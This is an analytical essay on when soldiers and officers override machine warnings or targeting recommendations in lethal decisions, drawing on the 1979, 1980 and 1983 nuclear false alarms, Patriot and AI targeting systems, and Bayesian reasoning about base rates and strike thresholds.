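# Moral Courage to Override Machine Recommendations in Lethal Decisions

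## What it means to override a machine in a lethal decision

Soldiers, watch officers and commanders authorised to use lethal force increasingly act on a machine's warning or recommendation. Sometimes one of them decides not to, and when the machine later proves wrong, people tend to call the decision moral courage. The situation is older than artificial intelligence. On 3 June 1980 a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles heading for the United States. The count then jumped to 200. In less than two minutes the command had sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines. Ten minutes later a display at the Pentagon's command centre also began to show 200, and the senior duty officer opened a conference call between the command posts. Soon his screen showed 220 missiles, all of which had supposedly landed.

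The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown to President Carter, describes the false alert. Brown wrote that the officers on duty suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the displays showing the computer's missile count also showed satellite and radar readings, which were blank. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attack on North America, assessed that no attack was under way. The bombers stood down 33 minutes after the first false display. The error came from a minicomputer that had put random 2s into messages that should have contained only zeros.

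An override is a person's decision not to act as the machine recommends, whether that means withholding force or using it. A refusal is an override that withholds force the machine's output would support. NORAD's assessment on 3 June was a refusal in this sense, although the people who made it had no weapons to fire.

### Three settings

The same word covers very different jobs. They differ in what the machine puts out, who receives it and how long that person has.

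An early-warning system uses satellites, radars and computers to report a missile launch or attack, including how many missiles there are, where they came from and where they are heading. Watch crews see this report first. In a timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, a satellite detects the hot plume of a Russian missile one minute after launch, and by minute four the crews at NORAD and US Strategic Command must report no, medium or high confidence in the warning. Crews can override the system through the confidence level they report. The president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, decides what to do next.

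Estimates vary of how long a president would have to decide whether to launch nuclear missiles. The Nuclear Threat Initiative allows at best two to three minutes of a missile flight of about thirty, if American land-based missiles are to leave before Russian warheads reach them. Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff, put it at three to seven minutes in a memoir that the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast would leave less time. In October 1979, a false report of such a launch off Oregon reached Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. It made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

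The estimates of a president's decision time assume a response before the warheads land. Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress requested, point out that a president can always decline to use nuclear weapons and keep gathering information. They also note that waiting could leave the country in a worse position in some circumstances.

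In air and missile defence, the decision is made much lower in the chain of command. The machine tracks objects in the sky, classifies them as friendly, hostile or unknown, and indicates which ones to engage. A small crew at a missile battery or aboard a ship receives this information. Course slides on the American Patriot system (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2004) give flight times of six to seven minutes for one Iraqi missile, the Al Hussein, and three to four minutes for another, the Al Samoud. Detection, identification and firing must all happen within that time.

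Speed of this kind reduces accuracy, and the American military has accepted that trade-off in writing. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 Strategic Command instruction, which newer rules may have replaced. Under it, commanders in a regional theatre of war get missile reports as fast as possible and accept more false ones, while warning of an attack on the United States itself leaves "little room for error". The drafters also conceded that no adjustment of the system could eliminate false reports, so someone will always have to deal with them.

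The third setting is target nomination, the selection of people, buildings or vehicles to attack. The machine is a decision-support system, software that sorts data and proposes targets, identifications or actions for a person to accept or reject. An analyst or targeting officer usually sees the proposal first, then a commander. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the American Maven Smart System, which uses computer vision and other data to identify targets. With it, twenty people in one Army corps performed comparably to a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people in the Iraq war.

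The pace of the campaign, rather than an incoming missile, limits the time for decisions in this work. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. According to early press accounts, operators of Lavender, an Israeli system that generated targeting recommendations in Gaza, had only seconds for each decision. Kahn and colleagues think those accounts are likely incorrect and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels human commanders had accepted. If they are right, an analyst who rejects a name is disagreeing with a commander's rule as much as with the software, which makes the disagreement harder to voice.

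### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of human control usually distinguish between being "in the loop," where a person must approve each use of force, and being "on the loop," where the system acts unless a person stops it.

The Patriot missile system can operate with different levels of human control. In semi-automatic mode, according to the MIT slides, the system queries and the crew responds. In automatic mode, it engages without crew input, which is faster and leaves people less to think through. A crew that watches and can still halt the engagement is "on the loop." A psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s wrote for CNAS, a Washington think tank, in 2017 that it was among the first American weapons able to apply lethal force with little direct human oversight.

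Doubt demands more of an operator on the loop than of one in the loop, because inaction has a different result in each arrangement. An operator in the loop who has doubts can hesitate, ask a question or let the moment pass, and no missile is launched. An operator on the loop who does the same has in effect consented to the strike. To refuse, that operator must reach a firm view and intervene before the system fires, and the intervention is a visible act that superiors may later ask them to justify.

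Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* describes effective control of Patriot as a condition in which the operators are the ultimate decision-makers. A crew with the formal power to approve every shot still falls short of that if it approves whatever the system recommends.

Nuclear forces mix these arrangements: a president is in the loop for a launch order, but other steps begin before anyone has judged the warning. Brown told Carter that Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines even when it knew the data were ambiguous, so that the bombers would survive if the attack was real. The Soviet Union went further in the 1980s with a system called Perimeter, which kept a few officers in the loop in a deep bunker. If contact with the leadership had ceased and nuclear weapons were detonating, these officers, with almost nobody left to consult, could send up rockets that would transmit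 launch orders to the missile silos.

### The two directions of override

Whether an override was right depends on two things, its direction and the accuracy of the machine.

| | The machine was wrong | The machine was right |
|---|---|---|
| **The person withheld force (a refusal)** | People who posed no threat survive | A real attacker gets through |
| **The person used force against the machine's output** | The person stops an attacker that the machine missed | The person attacks someone whom the machine had correctly cleared |

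Nearly all the admiration goes to people in the top left cell. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov is famous for reporting in 1983 that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. It is hard to think of anyone as famous for correctly firing on something a computer had marked as harmless.

Part of the explanation is that people tend to blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same, according to psychological research cited by Kahn and colleagues. Someone who wrongly declines to shoot can therefore expect more leniency than someone who wrongly shoots. A correct refusal also makes a better story, because it saves people who would otherwise have died after a machine malfunctioned. An officer who correctly fires against the computer's classification appears to be simply doing the job.

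Armed forces do not always judge errors this way. Under the 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses, the operator of a regional missile-warning system who fails to release a report of a genuine missile has committed a "mission failure". If the operator releases a false report, the remedy is a cancellation message and a correction by voice. This gives operators good reason to pass on a doubtful warning. The rule is defensible. One lesson Brown drew for Carter was that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one. Ignoring a real alarm belongs in the top right cell of the table, and it could mean the loss of a city.

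### Courage and misplaced trust

Moral courage is the readiness to do what one judges right at a risk to career, reputation, standing or peace of mind. Physical courage is the readiness to face injury or death. *Courage and the Limits of Morality*, a U.S. Naval Academy class for future officers, describes physical courage as "grit under fire". *What is Courage*, a textbook chapter from Kwantlen Polytechnic University, illustrates the difference with a firefighter who runs into a burning building and a whistleblower who may lose a career. Military writers tend to describe moral courage in everyday terms. The 33rd Fighter Wing's *Moral courage takes action despite consequences* lists ridicule, punishment and the loss of a job or social status among the risks. The U.S. Air Force's *Do you have moral courage* gives the example of a subordinate who tells a senior officer that his idea is bad,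 and why.

Philosophers dispute whether conduct without bodily risk counts as courage. Even if the definition is accepted, it has consequences that popular accounts of refusal overlook. Because it refers to what a person judges right, someone who is mistaken can show moral courage, and so can someone who uses force. Because it also requires risk, a correct refusal that every colleague and superior welcomes may be excellent work without being brave. The Naval Academy class also covers whether courage can be dangerously excessive as well as lacking. An operator who overrides sound warnings out of pride in his independence could be an example of such excess.

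Two opposite errors of trust make it hard to know when to override a machine. One is automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy or the other evidence warrants. Suppose software labels a truck as a rocket launcher, but the officer at the screen can see on clear video a farmer unloading hay. An officer who approves the strike because of the label shows automation bias. Automation bias can also lead to inaction, as when people overlook a danger because no alarm has sounded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of both forms from older automated systems, in settings such as aviation. It also cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis.

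Algorithm aversion is rejecting advice from a machine whose record warrants accepting it. For example, a gunner might fire on an aircraft that his system marks as friendly because he trusts his own eye more, even though the system has reliably told friendly aircraft from hostile ones for years. Algorithm aversion can therefore end in a killing, just as automation bias can.

Both definitions depend on what the evidence supported at the time. An operator who follows a reliable machine when it happens to fail is unlucky, and may not be biased. Researchers often have to use a cruder measure. In their experiment on aircraft identification, Kahn and colleagues counted following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting right advice as algorithm aversion. They acknowledge that the second count cannot fully separate distrust of the machine from participants' confidence in their own first answers.

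A slower danger is moral deskilling, in which people lose the ability to make moral judgments through lack of practice, here because machines take over the work. An officer who has approved a thousand sound recommendations may be out of practice at asking whether the next one is right. There is little direct evidence of this in lethal decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a related but more general point, that automation bias discourages active reasoning and checking, which can weaken people's judgement and their ability to act independently.

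### Three questions for every case

In June 1980, the evidence in front of the officers justified their doubt. No satellite or radar had reported a launch, and PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* notes that the displays showed a seemingly random number of missiles and no consistent pattern of attack. A hunch that happened to be correct would not have been justified in this way, even though it would also have kept the bombers on the ground.

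Those who acted on the doubt seem to have faced very little pressure or punishment. Brown's memorandum mentions no superior who pressed for confirmation of an attack and no officer who suffered for denying one, though such friction might not appear in a letter to the president. Assessing the warning was NORAD's job, and the blank sensor readings gave the others on the call strong reason to agree. On this evidence, the refusal was correct and took no great moral courage.

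Other people could also have caught the error, since several command posts were comparing displays and a president would still have had to give the order. When the same fault returned on 6 June, despite a software change meant to catch it, NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays. Brown told Carter that the human safeguards had worked well. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, was less reassured, because a Soviet missile test at the same hour or a serious political crisis might have led officials to launch the bombers or do something worse. His point applies to any account in which one person averts a catastrophe. Such an account has to establish what the other people in the chain would have done, and how much they would have known, if that person had simply passed the warning on.

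## The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the centre that ran the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when its computers reported five incoming American missiles. He told his superiors that the alarm was false. Headline writers later called him "the man who saved the world", and his is the best-known story of one person averting a catastrophe.

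Most of what is known about that night comes from Petrov, who gave interviews after the incident became public in the 1990s, and from the American journalist David Hoffman, who interviewed him for *The Dead Hand*, a history of the arms race. Pavel Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) calls documentary evidence on Soviet nuclear accidents "virtually nonexistent". Historians rely instead on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, and these sources conflict on points that affect how much credit Petrov deserves.

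### The night at Serpukhov-15

The centre stood at Serpukhov-15, a military settlement south-west of Moscow. Its satellite system, Oko (an old Russian word for "eye"), was meant to give the Soviet leadership more warning of an attack. Soviet radars could detect warheads only after they had risen above the horizon, which left fifteen minutes at most. Satellites that detected the launch itself might extend this to thirty, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). *Nuclear Near Miss* (Russia Matters, 2018), which draws mainly on Hoffman, reports that the military had accepted Oko for service in December 1982, before it was fully ready.

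Petrov, then 44, was an engineer and deputy head of the department of combat algorithms. He spent most of his time refining Oko's software and regularly worked twelve-hour shifts at the centre to keep up with the system. That night he was standing in for a sick colleague, according to a case study by Chatham House, the London international affairs institute.

The first hours passed quietly. Then a siren went off and a wall panel lit up with the word "LAUNCH" in red. The system rated the detection "high reliability". It then reported more launches, five in all, and the warning changed to "MISSILE ATTACK". Petrov's crew began to panic, according to Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025), which retells the account in Hoffman's book. *The Soviet False Alarm Incident and Able Archer 83* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2022) instead describes "LAUNCH" as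 an automatic order to prepare for retaliation. That is hard to reconcile with Podvig's description of Soviet procedure, under which only the political leadership could authorise the first step towards a launch.

The crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. They could also look at the images from the satellites' sensors. Podvig writes that this visual check did not confirm the detection, but Chatham House says that poor weather prevented any visual check. Petrov therefore had some evidence against the warning in Podvig's account, but only a lack of evidence for it in Chatham House's.

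Petrov had about ten minutes to decide whether the alarm was real, according to Russia Matters. He then reported to the command centre of the early-warning army, one level above him, that he judged the alarm to be false, and after that he could only wait.

No missiles arrived. A high-level commission investigated for the defence minister and reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. Forden and colleagues later worked out how that could have happened. The satellite then watching the United States, Cosmos 1382, was almost 32,000 kilometres up, near the top of its orbit. When the alarm sounded, the satellite was in line with the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base, a major missile field in Montana that lay between them. Near the autumn equinox, high clouds over Montana could have reflected sunlight towards the satellite one after another, causing the computer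 to count a series of launches.

Oko's designers had tried to prevent false alarms from reflected sunlight. The satellites viewed the missile fields at a shallow angle, so that reflected light would pass through a lot of air and lose most of its strength. But light reflected off high clouds would have avoided much of that air. Forden and colleagues present this explanation as a guess, but it fits the Soviet military's apparent response. In 1984 it began keeping a backup satellite over the Atlantic, which viewed the same fields from a very different angle, so that at least one view would always be free of reflections. The explanation also casts doubt on the Chatham House account that Petrov checked other Oko satellites and found matching readings, because the same reflection should not have reached satellites in different positions.

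### Whether he disobeyed

Popular accounts often describe Petrov as defying his orders. According to RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, he was supposed to pass the warning up a chain of command that would then approve a nuclear counterstrike, and he didn't. *The Man Who Saved the World*, a short profile from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, also describes him as acting "despite protocol".

More detailed accounts of his post make this doubtful. Forden and colleagues write that the centre's task was to validate the satellites' warnings before they went to the main early-warning command. If so, an officer who judged a warning invalid was doing the centre's job. Chatham House also says Petrov was responsible for verifying the warning and relaying his assessment, but describes him as acting "in spite of the standard operating procedures". This may refer to the timing, since protocol required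 him to inform his supervisors and he tried to verify the warning first.

Another reason to doubt that Petrov blocked anything is that, according to Podvig, the computer's alarm went automatically to the army command centre. It appears to have travelled through the whole chain to the General Staff, which ran the armed forces. Forden and colleagues had already thought this possible, because Petrov's later account suggests that the General Staff was calling him for more information. If Podvig is right, the General Staff already had the computer's report when Petrov sent a second one contradicting it.

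Petrov certainly rejected the computer's warning after checks had found nothing wrong with the computer. It is much less clear whether he disobeyed an order.

### The reasons he gave

Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because it showed so few missiles. His superiors had repeatedly told him that an American attack would be a single massive strike intended to overwhelm Soviet forces. PBS quotes him as saying that when people start a war, "they don't start it with only five missiles." He also thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even though U.S.-Soviet relations were bad.

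His second reason was that he distrusted the system, which was new. False alarms were known to happen, and he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. According to Chatham House, the reliability rating also made him suspicious, because the console showed a "3", the highest level, and the system was technically incapable of a rating that high in those conditions. Someone without his background would probably have taken the rating as a reason to trust the alert.

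The third reason, given in most accounts, is that ground radars showed no missiles. But if a missile takes about thirty minutes to arrive and the radars give at most fifteen minutes' warning, they would also have shown nothing for the first fifteen minutes of a real attack. Petrov had about ten minutes, so on these figures the blank radars could hardly have justified his judgement when he made it, though they could confirm it soon afterwards.

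Petrov's argument that a real attack would involve more missiles was sound, but it worked only because the false alarm happened to show so few. Geoffrey Forden's account for PBS raises the possibility that the same sunlight could have produced hundreds of false launches. The warning would then have matched the attack Petrov had been told to expect, and the number of missiles, which was his best reason to doubt the warning, would have been a reason to believe it.

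Petrov did not claim to have been certain that the alarm was false. He spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut", and later put the odds that the attack was real at fifty-fifty. Most accounts say he told his superiors flatly that the alarm was false. If so, he sounded more certain than he was. The next section estimates more carefully how likely a real attack was, given all he knew.

Petrov said he was just doing his job. In a 2004 interview with the Moscow News, quoted by Russia Matters, he said that foreigners tended to exaggerate his heroism and that he had been "in the right place at the right moment."

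### Whether he saved the world

The claim that Petrov saved the world also assumes that, without his call, his superiors would have believed the warning and that they would then have launched before anything hit them. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) states the popular view that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have answered an American launch with a devastating counterattack, but Soviet procedure treated a satellite warning very differently from a real attack.

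In Podvig's reconstruction of that procedure, a warning went from the early-warning army to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces and then to the General Staff. If the duty officer there considered it valid, he would set up a conference call that probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. They could agree to send what Podvig calls a preliminary command. This command made the missile forces physically able to carry out a launch order, which they could not do in peacetime, but did not itself order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, which normally meant nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and even then the leaders could decide not to respond.

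Soviet planners had reasons to wait until an attack hit before retaliating. They had no radars far enough forward to give the leadership much time, so launching on a warning alone would have been extremely risky. They also needed only a small part of their force to survive. In one Soviet document that Podvig cites, the assumption was that about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack and that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States. In the early 1980s the military began preparing to fire while an attack was still under way, but it would still have had to detect explosions first.

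Earlier false alarms followed the same pattern. On 13 January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing the system to a visiting party official and ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. This sent an alarm of a missile attack from China to every higher command centre, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 there was another false alarm when a computer processed an American missile trajectory used for calibration as if it were real. Neither alarm set off the procedure for retaliation.

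An incident in the mid-1970s was even closer to Petrov's situation, although it involved no missile warning. A technical fault sent the command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatically generated order to go on combat alert. One of the roughly thirty centres obeyed. The officers at the others, who are little known outside the field, recognised the order as an error and did not act on it.

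Podvig concludes that the higher centres would probably have recognised the 1983 alarm as false anyway, and that accounts of the danger are somewhat exaggerated. He told Korducki, "Nobody would've pressed the button". He still thinks Petrov's decision was commendable and took courage in a rigid hierarchy proud of its computers.

Russia's UN mission described the procedure in much the same way in January 2006, when Petrov came to New York to receive an award at the United Nations. Its statement, quoted by RFE/RL, denied that either country could make or even consider a decision to use nuclear weapons on data from a single source. Several systems would have to confirm an attack, including satellites, ground radars and intelligence reports. The Russian government has an interest in saying that one officer's mistake could never have led to the use of its nuclear weapons, and the statement goes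 too far in denying that leaders could even consider such a decision. But its claim that confirmation was required agrees with Podvig's independent reconstruction.

The best reply to all this is that the Soviet leaders were frightened. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had begun Operation RYaN, a worldwide search for signs that the United States was preparing a first strike, and by 1983 he was leading the country. On 1 September that year Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that they took for an American spy plane, killing all 269 people on board. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB chief of foreign counterintelligence, told the Baltimore Sun in 2003 that the danger lay in the leadership thinking, "The Americans may attack, so we better attack first". If the responsible officer had confirmed the warning, it would have reached people already inclined to believe it.

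Kalugin feared a Soviet first strike, however, and Podvig maintains that the Soviet Union had neither the capability nor a plan for one against American strategic forces. A false alarm would also have become obvious in about half an hour, when nothing exploded. Petrov's silence or agreement could have led to war only if the leaders had abandoned their own procedure within that half-hour. That possibility can't be dismissed, because frightened people sometimes abandon procedures and the evidence for this one is fragmentary.

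The leadership might instead have sent the preliminary command, which seems to me a less dramatic but more likely outcome, and one also worth avoiding. Podvig thinks the threshold for sending it was not prohibitively high, since it was not a launch order. Chatham House regards Petrov's report as having prevented that step. The command would have made Soviet missiles ready to receive a launch order during one of the tensest months of the Cold War, because of sunlight reflected off clouds. Petrov's call made that less likely, but nobody can say by how much, since there is no evidence that the General Staff was about to act on the alarm.

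### Praise and a reprimand

Petrov recalled that Yuri Votintsev, who commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, praised him immediately after the incident. He said he had also been promised a reward, but he never received it. Investigators pressed him hard about why he had not written down the details of the alarm as it happened. His superiors later reprimanded him over the missing paperwork and reassigned him, according to RFE/RL. He retired early and afterwards had a nervous breakdown.

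Petrov believed that the investigators were looking for a scapegoat because they would rather blame a person than admit that the military had rushed faulty equipment into service. In the 2004 interview he said that nobody could decorate him because then "someone would have had to take the rap", above all the eminent academicians who had received billions to develop the system.

This account comes mostly from Petrov himself. It is plausible that being right was part of his problem, because a false alarm meant that someone had to explain the software's failure. As far as anyone has reported, the reprimand concerned the log, not his judgment of the alarm. This counts against the idea that he disobeyed a direct order, which would have been easier to charge him with. An officer in his position could still be punished after making the right decision, since superiors who cannot fault the decision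 can usually fault something else he did during the crisis.

The incident remained secret until Votintsev disclosed it in the early 1990s. Public recognition then came mainly from abroad. Petrov received awards in the United States and Germany and was the subject of a 2014 documentary. He died in 2017, but the news did not become widely known for about four months.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

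American officers had faced more convincing warnings than Petrov's, and no individual became famous for rejecting them. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's two command centres showed a full-scale Soviet attack. The pattern matched what officers had trained for, with incoming missiles aimed at American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Senior officers convened a threat assessment conference, the second of three levels of emergency call. Minuteman missile crews received a preliminary warning. The president's airborne command post took off without him aboard, and at least ten fighters also took off.

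Petrov's argument would have been useless here, because there was nothing odd about the number of missiles. Instead, according to PBS, officers reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with the radar stations within minutes. Neither showed an attack, and they cancelled the alert. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, adds that relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time, which made people sceptical from the start.

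The NORAD false alarm occurred when software simulating an attack, which NORAD was using to test its computers, passed into the live display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce exactly how this happened. The National Security Archive calls the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, a distortion. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditors, records that NORAD built a separate testing facility to keep test data out of the live system.

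Sensors that detected no missiles also revealed that the alarms of June 1980 were false. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, partly because different posts were seeing different numbers. The system was designed to allow comparisons between different types of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine and radars detect the missile itself, so a single natural phenomenon is unlikely to fool both.

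The officers were also well practised at doubting warnings. In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine conferences about readings that turned out to be neither threatening nor ambiguous launches, and another 78 about possible threats to North America. Doubt was easiest at NORAD, whose own screens received their data by another route and never showed the false missiles, according to Brown's U.S. Department of Defense memorandum to President Carter. NORAD's officers could therefore declare the warning false without contradicting their own screens.

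Hart and Goldwater agreed with Brown that the human part of the system had worked, and added that the United States had been nowhere near launching a nuclear war. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a minute-by-minute reconstruction on Podvig's website, is more critical. NORAD had given an all-clear by 2.28 a.m. on 3 June, three minutes after the first false display, and assessed the information as false again at 2.40. Nine minutes later the duty officer at the Pentagon still raised the call to a threat assessment conference, and because such a conference was in session, the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The senators thought the officer raised the call to end the matter and make sure everybody knew there was no threat, an explanation the reconstruction criticizes as much too generous.

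On 6 June, when everyone knew the system was producing errors, Strategic Air Command sent its crews to start their engines again and kept its alert going for thirteen minutes after the conference had ended. The officers followed a checklist. The reconstruction suggests that the checklist had no option for distrusting the system, and that nobody felt able to improvise one.

Officials far from the sensors could be in a worse position than the duty officers. The National Security Archive's briefing book includes a story from Robert Gates's memoir about Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. His military aide woke him with a call at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems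 had detected no launches. The Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. Sources also disagree about the hour of the November alarm, which UPI (2019) places at 3 a.m. and PBS shortly before nine. June seems the better fit because the false displays that night began at about 2.25 a.m. and showed first 200 missiles and later 2,020.

If the June date is right, Brzezinski was preparing for war over a warning that NORAD had already rejected. Even if it isn't, the story lends some weight to the worry about Andropov. An alarm can reach a leader before the correction does, and an intelligent, well-informed official may believe the alarm.

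These cases weaken the argument that safety depends on having a brave individual at the console. The Americans dismissed a false alarm far more convincing than Petrov's by checking a second kind of evidence that their system gave them. Petrov had no such evidence in time, so his decision rested much more on his own judgement. The Soviet military responded by adding a second line of sight, which would help the next officer on duty.

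Procedures also do not remove the need for people who will speak up. In June 1980 the officers knew within minutes that the warning was false, but the alert lasted half an hour because the next steps on the list went ahead anyway. To stop them, someone had to say early on that the matter was closed. Nobody did, although this was a smaller act than defying a computer over nuclear war.

The American check also depended on the sensors showing no missiles. On 15 March 1980, less than three months before the June alarms, Soviet forces fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands for training. One of them produced readings unusual enough to prompt a threat assessment conference. If the faulty chip had started inserting 2s that day, the duty officers would have checked the satellites and radars and found real missiles.

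## Working out whether the machine is wrong

Petrov later put the odds that the attack was real at fifty-fifty. That was probably far too high given the base rate, which is how often the reported event happens at all, regardless of any warning, and which no console displays. Missile attacks on nuclear powers are so rare that even a good warning system can give far more false alarms than true ones.

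People who overlook the base rate tend to confuse two probabilities. If a system detects 95 per cent of attacks, then 95 per cent is the chance of an alarm given an attack. The operator needs the chance of an attack given an alarm. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gets from one to the other. In its odds form it reads:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds before the alarm × P(alarm if attack) / P(alarm if no attack)

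The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the alarm sounds when there is an attack than when there isn't. Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio, provided the pieces don't share errors.

### An alarm in the night

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of a missile attack is 1 in 100 a year, or about 1 in 36,500 on any one night. The system detects 95 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm one night in 1,000. An alarm therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by a likelihood ratio of 0.95 divided by 0.001, which is 950. This raises the odds from about 1:36,500 to roughly 1:38, so the chance that the attack is real is about 2.5 per cent.

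Suppose the screen shows only five missiles, and that such a small number is 50 times more likely in a false alarm than in an attack. The odds of a real attack fall by a further factor of 50, and the probability drops to about 0.05 per cent, or 1 in 2,000.

Petrov's situation was similar. Even if the tension of 1983 had raised the yearly risk of an attack to 1 in 10, the chance that the warning was real would still have been only 0.5 per cent. For that chance to reach 50 per cent on these figures, he would have had to believe before the siren went off that there was a 1 in 20 chance of an American attack that night. These results depend heavily on the factor of 50, which is a guess. Without it, a yearly risk of 1 in 10 gives a chance of about 21 per cent, which is too high to ignore.

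A machine with fewer false alarms changes the answer a great deal. Suppose false alarms come one night in 100,000, or about once in 274 years, and the other starting assumptions stay the same.

| False alarms | Chance of attack after an alarm | Chance if it shows only five missiles |
|---|---|---|
| One night in 1,000 | 2.5% | 0.05% |
| One night in 100,000 | 72% | 5% |

An officer with Petrov's reasons and the better machine would dismiss a 1 in 20 chance of a real attack. Refusal becomes harder to justify as machines improve, even though the officer's reasoning is no worse. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, cites analysts who think artificial intelligence could reduce both false alarms and missed attacks. If they are right, an operator who dismisses an alarm as Petrov did will be wrong more often.

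### Published estimates

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses American records from 1977 to 1983, which give some idea of how often false alarms happen. A report from a single sensor could start a conference of the lowest level, and there were between 43 and 255 of these a year. There were either none or two threat assessment conferences, the next level up, each year, and six in all. That is about one every 430 nights, so the first machine in the example is somewhat better than the real one was. No conference of the highest level, which brings in the president, is known to have taken place.

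Barrett and colleagues used these records and many assumptions to estimate the yearly chance that the United States or Russia would launch missiles because of a false alarm. The mean was 2 per cent and the median 0.9 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 0.02 to 7 per cent. The interval is wide partly because there is almost no evidence on what leaders do when they receive a false alarm. The paper's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) counts one relevant case in calm times. In 1995 Russian leaders received a warning of a possible submarine-launched missile and did not retaliate. The object was a Norwegian scientific rocket. Based on that case alone, the model's average estimate of the chance that leaders would launch the next time is 1 in 3.

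Other estimates are higher. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) concluded from NORAD data that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises if the superpowers were ready to launch on warning. *What Are the Odds?* (Lundgren, 2018) put the expected probability of nuclear war over the previous 66 years at more than 50 per cent. That averages about 1 per cent a year, the same as the illustrative attack risk, but it includes wars that start by mistake or grow out of conventional fighting, so the risk of a deliberate attack on a quiet night must be lower.

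An operator needs to know how often an alarm is true, but these figures estimate how often a false alarm might lead to war. Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, come closer by estimating a base rate from two centuries of wars. They put the chance that someone attacks NATO at 8.8 per cent a year. But that counts attacks of every size, and in their data on defeated defenders only about 2 per cent of wars killed between one and ten million people. An attack on that scale would happen about once in 500 years.

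For the first machine in the example, the chance that an alarm is real is 19 per cent with the 8.8 per cent base rate and 0.5 per cent with the once-in-500-years rate. Only the second rate comes close to describing the event that a missile-warning system reports.

### How sure is sure enough

A probability does not settle what to do, because the two possible mistakes may differ in cost. Let p be the probability that the attack or target is real, L the harm of a wrong strike, and G the loss from missing a right one. Striking carries an expected harm of (1 − p) × L, and holding fire carries an expected loss of p × G. Striking is the better choice only when the second is larger, which gives a threshold:

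strike only if p > L / (L + G)

If L is nine times G, the threshold is 90 per cent. No figure in the table reaches it, including the 72 per cent. An officer with the better machine should therefore refuse to strike even though they believe the attack is probably real. An alarm alone would justify a strike at this threshold only if false alarms came less often than once in about 950 years.

G is easy to overstate. Launching nuclear missiles does not stop those already on their way, so holding fire sacrifices the forces and options that a prompt launch would have saved, not the cities under attack. L is a nuclear war begun by mistake. L could be far more than nine times G, and at 999 times the threshold is 99.9 per cent. A ship's crew facing an aircraft is in a different position, because a missile fired in time can save the ship. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent.

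Every action also has its own threshold. Starting a bomber's engines does very little harm if the alarm is false. If that harm is a hundredth of the loss from leaving the bomber on the ground in a real attack, the threshold is just under 1 per cent, and an alarm with a 2.5 per cent chance of being true is enough. This is why Strategic Air Command could defend starting engines on a warning that NORAD was right to reject. Launching the bombers is riskier because, as Standley and colleagues point out, doing so on a false alarm could prompt the enemy to decide to launch on warning.

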